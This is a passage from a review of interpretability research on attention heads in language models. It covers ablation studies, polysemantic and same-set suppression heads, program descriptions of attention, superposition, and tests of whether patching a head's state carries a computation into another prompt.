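Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026), in *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, removed heads of both kinds from 17 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The task was to continue patterns such as AAABAAA, where the next item is B. For example, the answer to "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat" would be "risk". Each prompt included three solved examples of the same pattern with other words.

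They ranked heads again for this task, using an efficient estimate of the patching effect for function-vector heads. The concept ranking favoured heads whose outputs were alike for the same pattern in English words, German words and symbols, and in open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They then set growing numbers of heads to zero, starting from the top of each ranking, and compared the accuracy with the average after removing the same number of random heads:

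$$\text{extra loss}(k)=\text{accuracy without }k\text{ random heads}-\text{accuracy without the top }k$$

Averaged over the models, the extra loss for function-vector heads peaked at 42.6 percentage points, when 12.5% of all heads had been removed. For concept-vector heads, it peaked at 20.7 points, when 19.5% had been removed. In all 17 models, removing either kind reduced accuracy more than removing random heads, on average over the first 30% of heads removed. In Llama-3.1-70B, removing 125 function-vector heads, about 2.4% of the total, reduced accuracy from 71.5% to below the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

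These results qualify the idea that concept-vector heads have no causal effect. Opiełka and colleagues patched one head at a time, which could miss heads that share a function. Removing many heads at once can reveal their combined effect. The loss is also evidence that these heads are not just a backup.

However, the 20.7 points may not all be due to abstract concepts. In a model with 5,120 heads, 19.5% is about 1,000 heads, far more than the five that Opiełka and colleagues used to promote "sweet". At this size, the two groups probably share many heads, and Pinier and colleagues did not spare function-vector heads, whereas Yin and Steinhardt did when testing induction heads. Setting outputs to zero can also disturb a model for reasons largely unrelated to what the heads encode.

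AAABAAA is a pattern of identical and different items, so a head that encodes it in both English and German may still be doing generic sequence processing. The experiment shows that models depend on heads that encode patterns the same way across formats, but not that they depend equally on heads that do this for antonyms or causes.

### Repetition and novelty heads

Pinier and colleagues also compared the heads with brain recordings from people who completed the same patterns with icons. They took the 20 heads in Llama-3.1-70B whose outputs most resembled the signals from the front of the scalp and grouped them by where they attended. Seven *repetition heads* attended more to repeated items, such as the A's in AAABAAA, and nine *novelty heads* attended more to an item that appears only once, such as the B. The researchers then ranked all heads in the 17 models by how closely their attention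 matched these two profiles.

Removing novelty heads usually reduced accuracy less than removing random heads, and was never more than 0.3 points worse. In Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy was still 63.5% after 800 novelty heads were removed, while removing 800 random heads typically left it below 50%. Novelty heads attend to the item that appears only once, which is the correct answer in five of the eight patterns and which people also looked at more. Function-vector heads attend to the same item in those five patterns, so whether a head attends to the answer does not show whether it matters for accuracy.

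Removing repetition heads did more damage, with a peak extra loss of 11.2 points. In Llama-3.1-70B, these heads also tended to have high concept scores. However, later concept-vector heads do not depend on repetition heads for the information they encode about the pattern. When Pinier and colleagues removed the 130 strongest repetition heads from the model, accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from the later concept-vector heads every time.

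In this experiment's controls, removing only 25 heads that fitted neither profile, from the same range of layers, lowered accuracy by an average of 3.8 points. Removing 130 novelty heads from roughly the same layers lowered it by 15 points, nearly three times the loss from removing the repetition heads. So novelty heads may seem harmless in the full ranking partly because many of them are in layers that matter less.

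Some of the damage from removing concept-vector heads could also come from the layers they are in. The strongest 150 in Llama-3.1-70B lie between layers 22 and 39 of 80, whereas the random heads in the main comparison came from the whole model. Pinier and colleagues acknowledge that controls from matching layers would help separate the effect of a head's type from the effect of its location.

### Content and relations in everyday reasoning

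Studies of examples and puzzles leave open which heads matter when a model reasons about ordinary situations. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, gave models short problems such as "The painting is North of Ali. Ali turns around." The painting is still north of Ali, but people and models often got this wrong. They did better when the object was a distant city.

Studdiford and Lupyan scored and removed attention heads, though they often call them "neurons". They changed each problem in two ways. Replacing "North" with "South" changes the relation and the right answer, while replacing "painting" with "mountain" changes only the content. For each head, they estimated how much its output on the altered problem would shift the model's preference between the two answers. They classed heads as *abstraction-sensitive* if they responded more to changes in the relation,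 and as *content-sensitive* if they responded more to changes in the content.

Removing content-sensitive heads reduced the match between models' and people's patterns of success and error more than removing abstraction-sensitive or random heads did. This held when the researchers combined the results from 15 models. The outputs of content-sensitive heads also predicted people's accuracy better. Both results concern how closely a model resembles people, not how well it reasons.

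The evidence about accuracy is less consistent. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads again lowered accuracy the most. But in Gemma-4-12B, the model that Studdiford and Lupyan studied most closely, the coefficient for the comparison with random heads has the opposite sign, which suggests that removing random heads lowered accuracy more than removing content-sensitive heads did.

Abstraction-sensitive heads also differ from concept-vector heads. Studdiford and Lupyan did not select them for consistency across languages or formats, so a head that just carries the word "South" to the answer could qualify. They estimated only each head's direct effect on the output, which would miss heads that work by triggering later computation, as function-vector heads seem to do.

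Content-sensitive heads are not necessarily tied to particular words. A painting suggests a room and a mountain suggests a landscape, and a head that responds to this difference could be using a concept. Replacing "painting" with its French translation or with "portrait" would show whether the head responds to the kind of object or to the word.

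## What the same heads do on ordinary text

Researchers named most of the heads described so far based on what they do on prompts written for one purpose, such as repeated lists, puzzles and requests to find the fruit. Such prompts are a tiny part of the text that a model learns from. Kamath and colleagues warn that each head label in their diagrams describes the head's role on one prompt, and they do not expect the head to play only that role elsewhere. Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) add in *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models* that hand-made prompts leave out the irrelevant context that surrounds a task in real documents, so findings based on them may not apply to those documents.

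Luger and colleagues checked some of these labels with HeadVis, a tool that displays where a head attends across a large sample of ordinary text. They looked at the passages where each head was most active, regardless of topic. The rhyme-matching head in Claude Haiku 3.5 was fairly easy to describe. Two other labeled heads in the same model did more than their labels suggested. They could only partly explain another head, which had no label. Readers can now make similar checks on open models because Lin and Chanin (2026), in *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs*, released the same displays for more than 36,000 heads in 37 models.

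### A line-width head that also joins years

Some documents, such as old emails and court rulings, break their lines at a fixed width. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts these line breaks. The model estimates how many characters the current line contains, compares this with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word would fit. One early-layer head helps measure the width. It attends from one line break to the previous one and, with help from character-counting heads in the layer before, computes the length of the line between them. This head is a clear case of generic sequence processing, since a line's width does not depend on its content.

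On ordinary text, Luger and colleagues found two more behaviours in this head. Claude's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 after the first digit, so "1776" becomes "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". It also connects the pieces of long words, for example by attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability". Line breaks, years and split words account for most of the passages the researchers examined.

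These could still be one behaviour that only looks like several. To test this, Luger and colleagues recorded the head's queries, keys and outputs for the pairs of tokens between which it moves the most information. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Separately, they sorted the pairs with simple rules, such as "the first token is '1' and the next is a three-digit number". The resulting groups formed distinct clusters in the queries, keys and outputs, although the analysis had not used the rules. The researchers are therefore fairly confident that the behaviours are unrelated and the head is polysemantic.

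Luger and colleagues treat the clusters as a source of hypotheses, not as proof. Vectors can differ along a direction that has no effect on the attention score, and behaviours that overlap in the first few directions may separate in others. The researchers suggest, but did not run, a more direct test that would replace the head with three heads, each performing one behaviour, and check whether the three together reproduce the original output.

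Years and split words might also follow one rule, "attend to the previous piece of the same unit", and form separate clusters only because digits and letters have different vectors. But when the researchers tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only from 1000 to 1986, which makes a shared rule less likely. The feature analysis had suggested a rule that covers every year up to 1999, because the attention score on individual examples comes mainly from a feature for "current token is '1'" paired with a feature for the three-digit ending. The attention patterns had not revealed the 1986 limit either, and Luger and colleagues do not explain it.

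A general rule for joining pieces should treat 1986 and 1987 alike, but the head treats them differently. Its behaviour on years therefore seems to depend on particular endings that the model learned, as the surface reading predicts. The same head appears to process line breaks generically but years in a way tied to specific tokens.

### An answer-selection head without multiple-choice questions

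"Answer selection" describes a small group of heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku well on one multiple-choice prompt. Kamath and colleagues asked the model in what year World War II ended and gave it the options 1776, 1945 and 1865, labelled A to C. The heads carried the letter "B" from the tokens of the right option to the end of the prompt. Their attention scores came largely from the pairing of a "correct answer" feature at that option with a feature at the end of the prompt that represents being about to answer a multiple-choice question. When the researchers weakened the "correct answer" feature at option B and added it to another option, the model's answer changed.

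Luger and colleagues then examined one of these heads on ordinary text. The passages in which it was most active contained no multiple-choice questions. Such questions are rare in the data, so a head used only for them would be surprising. The attention patterns gave only a vague idea of what the head does instead. Principal component analysis did not make this clearer, because the queries, keys and outputs each formed one continuous cloud.

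The researchers learned more by splitting attention scores into pairs of features, as they had done for the rhyme-matching head. They compared a multiple-choice question, a function that classifies sentiment and a dialogue between two speakers. In each case, the OV circuit copied what was stored at the attended token. The QK circuit paired a feature that marks some content as relevant with a feature that indicates the model is about to produce content matching that mark. But the features differed between examples. The query feature for multiple-choice questions, for instance, was never active together with the key feature for sentiment. The head could therefore implement one behaviour or many that share a template.

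To decide between these possibilities, Luger and colleagues looked at the head's weights. If *f* is the vector of the "correct answer" feature and *g* is the vector of another feature, one can compare the two before and after the head computes its keys:

$$\cos(f,g)\approx 0\quad\text{but}\quad\cos(fW_K,\,gW_K)\ \text{is high}$$

The features that met both conditions were other ways of marking content as relevant, and were not specific to multiple choice. These features are separate in the residual stream, but the key matrix maps them close together, so a query that matches one tends to match the others. The same pattern appeared on the query side. In the line-width head, by contrast, the features closest to a feature for years were all about years.

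Luger and colleagues therefore lean towards the view that the head has one general behaviour, retrieving whatever the model has marked as relevant to what it is about to write. They remain unsure because they analysed only a handful of examples and did not survey the head systematically. They also lack a description of the behaviour precise enough to check against every passage, since "relevant" is so loose that few passages could count against it.

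The weights suggest a sharper test, which is to add the sentiment feature to option C. If the key matrix treats these features as nearly interchangeable, this should attract the head about as well as adding the "correct answer" feature. If only the "correct answer" feature worked, the head would more likely have a separate entry for each kind of task.

A head with one general behaviour of this kind would be close to generic sequence processing. It would resemble the last step that Sen Sharma and colleagues found in Llama-70B when the question comes before the list, in which the model finds the marked item, whatever it is. Other components would already have used knowledge of history to identify 1945 as the right answer before this head finds the mark.

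Studying a head on ordinary text can also simplify its description. Several studies of narrow tasks had found "negative heads" in GPT-2 small that systematically favour the wrong answer. *Copy Suppression* explains this with one rule that head 10.7 follows across the model's training data. If earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text, the head makes that token less likely. This mechanism accounts for 76.9% of the head's impact and applies to any token, which again fits the generic sequence processing interpretation. By contrast, the successor head in Pythia-1.4B has several functions, since it also copies tokens and forms acronyms.

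### A head that attends to what does not belong

Luger and colleagues also studied a middle-layer head that attends mostly between places, people and teams. Its attention was puzzling at first. In a passage about basketball, it attended from "Knicks" to "Kidd" but not from "Nets" to "Kidd", although Jason Kidd is best known for playing for the Nets. In new sentences the researchers wrote to explore this, the head attended from "Madrid" to Messi, who never played for Real Madrid, but not to Modrić, who did. It also attended from "Europe" to Zambia in a list of otherwise European countries.

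They then tested the pattern on 185 sentences that each named five cities and stated that all five were in a certain country, though only four were. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended more from the country to the foreign city than to any of the other four. A head that ignored the relation between cities and countries would do this about 20% of the time.

To examine how this works, Luger and colleagues computed the head's query for each country from the phrase "The country X" and its key for each city from "The city X is well known". They subtracted the group average from each vector to isolate what is distinctive about each country or city. A country's query had a mean cosine similarity of −0.47 with the keys of its own cities, compared with +0.01 for cities in other countries. In the residual stream, the similarity between a country and its own cities was positive, at +0.17. The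 head's query and key matrices therefore reverse a similarity that earlier layers produced.

The foreign city wins because the head suppresses the others, which is why Luger and colleagues call the behaviour *same-set suppression*. Suppose that each of the country's own cities has a score of −3 and the foreign city has a score of 0. (The numbers are invented, and other tokens are left out.) The foreign city then has a weight of

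$$\frac{e^{0}}{e^{0}+4e^{-3}}\approx 0.83$$

even though its key does not match the query at all.

The sentences don't indicate which city is foreign, so this behaviour depends on facts about the world. Position and repetition cannot explain it, so the concept reading fits better. The head does not need a separate entry for every pair of city and country, since reversing one general similarity would handle them all. However, all 185 sentences were in English and had the same form. Repeating the test in another language would show whether the head depends on familiar spellings.

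Kamath and colleagues found a similar reversal in heads that help Claude 3.5 Haiku judge statements. When the model was asked whether a banana is yellow, the features for "banana" and "yellow" raised the attention scores of *concordance heads*. They lowered the scores of *discordance heads*, which responded to "banana" and "red". When the researchers replaced "yellow" with "red" in the heads' queries, the model's answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished correct sums, such as 18 + 5 = 23, from incorrect ones, such as 18 + 6 = 23. This suggests that detecting a mismatch can be a general operation that works on several kinds of content.

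#### Examples that the rule does not explain

When Luger and colleagues returned to the ordinary text, same-set suppression explained much less. Some passages were not about places. In others, the head attended between places in the same region, with no odd one out, and many more were hard to classify. The researchers think they have isolated part of what the head does with places, but they do not claim to fully explain even the examples that involve places.

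They did explain one strange case, in which the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The passage was about a trip to Zambia and had earlier mentioned Chikumbuso, a Zambian charity. An earlier head attends from "a" to that name and writes features for Zambia into the residual vector at "a". The same-set suppression head then attends to "a" partly because those features do not fit Ivory Coast. The tokens alone don't reveal this reason, because it depends on the features stored at "a" and not on the word itself.

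Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced attention to "a" from 0.87 to 0.08. Attention was 0.10 with "Lusaka", the Zambian capital, and the median for the other 51 African countries was 0.27. Suppression of Zambia explains the low figures, but not why attention is so much higher with Ivory Coast than with a typical African country. The direction of attention also differs from the test sentences, where a country attended to the city that did not fit. Here, the country that does not fit attends to the rest of the passage.

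### Programs in place of heads

With a precise description of a head, one could predict its attention on any text. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) looked for short Python programs that could serve as such descriptions. They studied GPT-2 small, TinyLlama-1.1B, Llama-3B and BERT, an older Google model that reads text in both directions. They used text from TinyStories, a collection of simple stories.

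1. The researchers record a head's attention weights and summarise the largest 2.5% of them as a list of token pairs.
2. They give the summary to Claude Sonnet 4 and ask for a program that takes a sentence and predicts all the weights. The program can use standard tools for analysing grammar, but it has no access to the model's internal vectors.
3. They run the program, send its best and worst predictions back to Claude, and ask for one revision.
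4. They keep whichever version does better on stories that Claude has not seen.

This produced 1,664 programs, one for each head in the four models, at a total cost of about $150. To measure how well a program fits, Hayes and colleagues compare the real weights $A_{ij}$ with the predicted weights $\hat A_{ij}$:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\min(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}{\sum_{i,j}\max(A_{ij},\hat A_{ij})}$$

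In the invented list "apple, watch, monkey", the real weights were 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. A program that put all the weight on "apple" would have an overlap of 0.91/1.09, or about 0.83. Since the weights at each position sum to one, a program with an overlap of *J* places a share 2*J*/(1 + *J*) of the attention correctly. An overlap of 70% therefore means that the program places 82% of the attention correctly.

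When Hayes and colleagues chose the best program for each head from the whole collection, the median overlap was as high as 70%. They give the average as 69% for GPT-2 and 74% for TinyLlama in the main text, but as 61% and 67% in an appendix. For more than 95% of the heads in these two models, the best program was one that Claude had written for a different head, which suggests that many heads attend in similar ways.

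#### What replacing heads costs

The researchers also put the programs into the models. Each program replaces only a head's attention weights, and the head still computes its values and output as usual. They replaced 25% of the heads, starting with those the programs fit best, and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. In the best case, perplexity rose by an average of 16%. When they used programs from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program in a head that needs a positional one, perplexity rose by more than 1,000% after they had replaced 5–10% of the heads.

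Removing the heads altogether is a more informative comparison. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, this always did more damage than replacing them with programs. In TinyLlama, the two did equal damage until about a quarter of the heads had been removed or replaced. Hayes and colleagues infer that the heads easiest to fit are mostly *attention sinks*, which attend to the first token and contribute little.

The same caution applies to the results on six question-answering benchmarks. The models kept their accuracy with 30–40% of their heads replaced, but GPT-2 did almost as well when the researchers deleted the same heads instead, until about half were gone. TinyLlama's results were also nearly the same whether heads were replaced or deleted, up to about a third of them. For these two models, the benchmarks mainly show that many of the replaced heads are unnecessary for the tasks.

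Many heads had an overlap below 60%. BERT's heads were the hardest to fit, possibly because they can attend in both directions. In GPT-2, heads in early layers were generally harder to fit than those in late layers, while in Llama-3B the poorly fitted heads were spread throughout the model. Hayes and colleagues attribute the loss of accuracy at high levels of replacement mainly to the poorly fitted heads.

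#### Whether a program that fits shows that a head is generic

Whether a head's program is generic or conceptual depends first on what the program does. "Attend to the first token" is generic, but a program that finds the subject of a verb uses a grammatical category, and one that contains a list of fruits could support either the surface reading or the concept reading.

Ordinary text exposes a head's extra behaviours, but a program can fit the head well on that text and still miss a rare behaviour that matters. Suppose a head attends to the first token at nine positions out of ten and selects a fruit at the tenth. The program "always attend to the first token" would have an overlap of 9/11, or 82%, which is above the best median that Hayes and colleagues report. The filter heads in Llama-70B might look like this on TinyStories, since children's stories rarely contain a list followed by a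 request.

The programs also leave out what a head writes, so two heads with the same program could differ greatly in how much they matter, like the function-vector and novelty heads of Pinier and colleagues.

A poor fit is not evidence of a concept either. Claude could revise each program only once, so a better program might exist. A program that reads only text would also have trouble with a case like "Ivory" and "a", where the attention depends on features that an earlier head wrote.

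A table of the average attention from each type of token to every other type is an even simpler description of a head than a program. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* tests such tables in Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters. Early in training, replacing every head with its table left the models' predictions about as good as before. At that stage, a list of token pairs almost fully describes what the heads contribute, which is close to the surface reading. The real heads diverge from their tables around the time induction begins. After that, the size of a head's departure from its table indicates how much it responds to the particular text. The heads that rank highest on this measure include many that researchers had already linked to in-context learning, along with positional heads and heads that track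 content.

Attention patterns can also be useful without labels or programs. Katzy and colleagues trained a vision model to recognise the patterns that StarCoder2, a family of code models, produces on real Java files. They could predict whether a completion was correct from these patterns alone, with 55–70% accuracy depending on the task. Removing a few of the heads the analysis identified raised the models' accuracy by up to 13.6%, but removing too many made it collapse. The method locates heads that deserve closer study but doesn't show what they compute.

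### When a head is the wrong unit

Asking whether a head implements a concept assumes that each head does one thing, but for the line-width head, the answer differs between line breaks and years. Polysemantic heads also make ablation harder to interpret. As Kadem and Zheng point out, removing such a head disrupts several functions at once, so the result shows that the head matters but not which function was responsible. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) makes the related argument that giving heads discrete names obscures how they are connected.

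Later layers can often distinguish a polysemantic head's behaviours because the head's output has many dimensions, typically 64 or 128. The head can write information about years in one direction and about line breaks in another. A single MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so another component has to help distinguish its meanings. Luger and colleagues do not know whether the line-width head uses separate directions for its behaviours.

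Several heads can also produce one behaviour together. Claude 3.5 Haiku uses at least five heads in its first layer to count the characters in a line. Gurnee and colleagues found that each head's output lies roughly along a straight line, and that only the sum of the outputs forms the curve that represents the count precisely. One of the heads that detect the approaching end of a line gives similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left. The model distinguishes the two cases by adding the outputs of other heads that are sensitive to different distances.

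Each of these heads still makes sense on its own. A more serious problem for labelling heads would be *attention superposition*, in which a behaviour is visible only across several heads together. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for it by training a substitute for an attention layer in an 18-layer model (*Progress on Attention*). The substitute has 100,000 features, each of which can move information using a mixture of the layer's heads. When the researchers restricted every feature to one head, they needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and the features were harder to interpret. They call this moderate evidence for superposition and describe the work as preliminary.

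He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, estimated how common such sharing is in Pythia-160M. They trained about 6,000 small attention units to reproduce each layer of 12 heads, with only 64 units active at a time. They then counted how many of the original heads were needed to account for 90% of each unit.

| Original heads needed | Share of units |
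|---|---|
| One | About a half |
| Two | About a quarter |
| Three | About an eighth |
| More than three | About an eighth |

One unit copies only the word "you" after a repeated phrase. It draws almost equally on heads 5.0 and 5.7, though both are already recognisable as induction heads. Other units copy only surnames, or only Italian words. Luger and colleagues suggest that methods of this kind split up behaviours that belong together, because each unit can write along just one direction, while general copying needs many. The "you" and surname units may be fragments of one operation that works on any token. A researcher who counted them separately could mistake generic copying for a collection of narrow behaviours.

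In May 2026, Luger and colleagues still knew of no confirmed case of attention superposition in a real language model. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, may come close to one. They split each weight matrix into a sum of simple parts,

$$W\approx\sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$$

and trained the parts so that only a few are necessary on any given input. The model's output also has to survive when an adversary chooses which of the unnecessary parts to remove, and by how much. This makes it harder for a part to look unnecessary while secretly contributing.

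Bushnaq and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The parts in its attention layers usually span several heads. One set of parts attends to the previous token, which is a weak candidate for superposition because it is often easy to see a single head doing this. Another set detects "it" followed by a verb such as "is", which single heads are less known for doing. If the method works on larger models, it could show whether a filter head uses one mapping for every property or separate parts for fruit, vehicles and actors.

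## Moving a head's state into another prompt

Several of the strongest results so far came from moving part of a head's state between prompts. For example, a query taken from a "find the fruit" prompt makes Llama-70B pick the fruit from a different list in another prompt. But researchers often name a head after a task on weaker evidence, either that removing the head hurts performance on the task or that a probe can read the task from the head's output. Quirke tested whether heads that meet these criteria can also carry their supposed task into a new prompt, and none clearly did.

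### Four kinds of evidence

Quirke studied instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, using 25 prompts for each of five kinds of simple computation: arithmetic, comparing numbers, number properties such as being odd or prime, dates, and clock times. The prompts included opposite requests, such as "largest" and "smallest". Quirke distinguishes four kinds of evidence about a head.

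1. *Necessity*: setting the head's output to zero damages the model's answers.
2. *Decodability*: a probe can read the task from the head's output.
3. *Same-prompt repair*: after removing the head, putting its original output back at some of the tokens undoes the damage.
4. *Cross-prompt transfer*: putting the head's output from one prompt into another makes the model perform the first prompt's computation.

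To find candidates, Quirke removed one head at a time and measured how much the log-probability of the right answer fell. If $\Delta_f(h)$ is the fall on prompts of kind *f* when head *h* is missing, the head's score for a target kind is

$$s_h=\Delta_{\text{target}}(h)-\max_{f\neq\text{target}}\Delta_f(h)$$

so a head that matters equally for everything scores zero or less. Quirke then studied the five best heads for each model and kind of prompt.

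Bair, Xu and colleagues showed in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) that removing as few as five heads can cut performance on a benchmark by up to 60% while largely sparing unrelated tasks. But when they kept the important heads and removed most of the others, the models did poorly, so these heads are necessary for a task but not sufficient.

Decodability was the least informative test. A simple classifier identified the kind of prompt from the outputs of the five selected heads with 76–93% accuracy. It did at least as well with randomly chosen heads from the same layers, so high accuracy is weak evidence of anything specific to the selected heads.

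### Adding and subtracting hours

The clock-time prompts in Qwen are a case where the first three tests suggested more than the fourth confirmed. Quirke measures damage in nats, and each nat lost divides a probability by *e*, or about 2.7. Removing the five selected heads did 1.875 nats of damage, which divides the probability of the right answer by about 6.5. The worst damage to any other kind of prompt was 0.486 nats, a factor of 1.6.

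The most important of the five is head 0.0, the first head in the first layer. Restoring its output at the prompt tokens repaired 82% of the damage from removing it, while restoring it at the answer tokens repaired only 6%. The head therefore matters mainly while the model processes the prompt, which is when a head that recognises "add" or "subtract" would be active.

Suppose the source prompt is "What time is it two hours after 5:00?" and the target prompt is "What time is it two hours before 5:00?" (This example is invented, in the style of Quirke's prompts.) If the head's state encodes "add", moving it from the source to the target should make the model give 7:00 a higher probability than 3:00. In Quirke's experiment, moving the head's state from addition to subtraction prompts raised the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by 1.209, making it about 3.4 times as probable.

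A control produced a similar rise, so this result is not good evidence that the operation was transferred. In the control, Quirke took the state from prompts that required the same computation as the target but differed in other ways. The source answer rose by 1.338, slightly more than before, even though there was no operation to switch. Moving the states of all five heads gave the same pattern, with a rise of 1.328 when the operations differed and 1.600 when they matched. Impossible answers also became more probable. Quirke concludes that the head's state carries broad information about the source prompt, not the operation itself.

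This is plausible because the head is in the first layer, where it takes the token embeddings as input before any other component has processed them. Its output can therefore only mix information about individual tokens. Replacing that output throughout the prompt is a little like rewriting part of the text.

### What the controls rule out

Each of Quirke's controls addresses a different explanation for a change in the model's answer.

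| Control | State moved into the target prompt | Meaning of an equally large effect |
|---|---|---|
| Same computation | From a prompt that asks for the same computation in a different context | The effect comes from the context, not from a new operation |
| Same answer | From a prompt with the same answer but a different computation | The effect follows the answer or something broader |
| Same prompt | The target prompt's own state | The patching procedure itself disturbs the model |
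| Matched random | A random change of the same size | Any disturbance of that size would do |

Quirke also requires the transfer to change which answer ranks first. A small shift in log-probability shows that the head influences the model, but not that it has switched the computation.

The other heads that mattered while the model read the prompt also failed the transfer test. In the table, a repair of 1 means restoring the head at prompt tokens undid all the damage.

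| Model and kind of prompt | Head | Repair at prompt tokens | Change in source answer (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, times | 0.0 | 0.82 | +1.209 |
| Llama, digit properties | 0.5 | 1.00 | +0.001 |
| Llama, comparison | 8.11 | 0.95 | −0.210 |
| Llama, comparison | 6.4 | 1.04 | −0.015 |
| Mistral, dates | 25.12 | 1.02 | +0.001 |
| Mistral, comparison | 8.1 | 0.95 | +0.126 |

Most of these states had almost no effect in a new prompt. The exceptions were those of Qwen's clock-time head and Mistral's head 8.1. The state from head 8.1 raised the source answer relative to the correct one by 0.236 nats, compared with 0.279 nats for the same-computation control.

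When Quirke moved the states of all five of Mistral's comparison heads, the share of prompts where the right answer ranked first fell from 73% to 64.5%. It fell further in the same-answer control, from 72.5% to 60%. This comparison is harder to interpret because Quirke describes the control in two ways. In one description, the replacement prompt has the same answer as the original source. In the other, the source and target share an answer, so a real switch from "smallest" to "largest" would also lower accuracy. The control is clear evidence against a transfer of the operation only under the first description.

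Head 23.12, the most important head for Qwen's arithmetic, seems to help produce the answer rather than choose the operation. Restoring it at the answer tokens repaired all the damage, but restoring it at the prompt tokens repaired almost none. The head is also not specific to arithmetic. Removing it spoiled 9.2% of arithmetic answers and up to 10% of answers to other kinds of prompt, mostly about times.

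### How far the negative result goes

Quirke ran the full set of transfer controls on only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and computation. The models are small, the prompts follow fixed templates, and most of the transfer results for heads have no confidence intervals. Quirke also selected heads by how much damage disrupting them caused, so heads outside the top five could carry the operation.

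A failed transfer is convincing only if the method can detect a successful one. Quirke showed that the method can detect success when the prompt does not specify the task. Adding a function vector, built from a model's states on solved examples, raised Qwen's success on such prompts from 26.7% to 80%. When the prompt contained an explicit instruction to do the opposite, adding the same vector never worked. The head experiments resemble the second case, because inserting the state from the "after" prompt leaves the word "before" in the target prompt.

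The only successful override came from a two-layer model that Quirke trained to add and subtract. In one of three training runs, the model formed a compact state for the operation, and moving that state into another prompt changed the answer 94% of the time, compared with 33% for the strongest random control. The other two runs formed no such state, so they could not test the method. Because no override succeeded in a large language model, Qwen, Llama and Mistral may still have a transferable state, even though the heads tested did not transfer the computation under these conditions.

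One further experiment looked beyond single heads. In Qwen, the residual stream clearly encodes whether a problem such as (a + b) × c has a plus or a minus inside the brackets. Quirke added the direction that separates the two and checked whether the model then used the other operation. It did so in 0 of 32 attempts each way. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate *p* satisfies

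$$(1-p)^{32}=0.025,\qquad p\approx 0.109$$

so a success rate above 11% is unlikely. A second type of problem gave the same result. For the multiplication problems, however, the intervention barely affected the model in one of the two directions, which makes that half of the evidence weaker.

### Patching can open an unused route

A transfer that succeeds can also mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate the problem with a network that simply copies a number. It turns the input *x* into three hidden values and then combines them:

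$$h=(x,\,0,\,x),\qquad y=2h_2+h_3=x$$

The first value has no connection to the output, the second is always zero, and the third does all the work. To patch one direction *v*, of length 1, from another input's hidden vector *h′*, one computes

$$h\leftarrow h+(v\cdot h'-v\cdot h)\,v$$

Let *v* be (1, 1, 0)/√2, which leaves out the third value. If the input is 1 and the patch comes from an input of 5, the hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The two inputs give different first values, which don't affect the output. The patch uses that difference to change the second value, which is normally zero but does affect the output.

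Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small on sentences about John and Mary. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the heads that signal which name to avoid and the heads that read this signal, but it contributes almost nothing to the task. The researchers trained one direction in this MLP and another in the residual stream, so that patching either one would make the model prefer the wrong name. The table gives the share of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. Values above 100% mean the preference reversed on average.

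| What they patched | MLP in layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by the search | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction, without the part that the next step ignores | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole vector | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, all three patches give consistent results. In the MLP, one direction appears to carry nearly half the signal, yet patching everything slightly strengthens the right answer. The search found a more effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP learned. They recommend searching in the residual stream because the signal cannot reach later layers without passing through it.

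#### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed the search method, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They apply the test from the middle row of the table to the copying network and find that even the third value fails, although it does carry the input. Removing the part that the output ignores leaves only 20% of the effect, so the output reaches 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation leaves the misleading direction with 40%, so in this network the test wrongly ranks it above the third value.

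Wu and colleagues also point out that the patch in GPT-2's MLP changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they would consider a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had already defended their measure, arguing that several components often share a signal and that three patches of this size would reliably change the answer.

The reply weakens the test that removes the ignored part, but it does not explain why one direction in a layer has a large effect when the whole layer has almost none, or why random weights work even better. The suspicion about the MLP direction therefore still seems justified.

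The warning applies mainly to patches of selected directions, because replacing a head's whole query or output cannot separate two directions within it that normally cancel out. Patching a group of heads chosen by a trained search could still create a combination of states that never occurs in normal use, so it helps to check that the model depends on those heads. Sen Sharma and colleagues removed the filter heads and found that accuracy fell sharply, which would be surprising if patching them had only opened a route the model doesn't normally use.

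### Simplified descriptions can fail on new data

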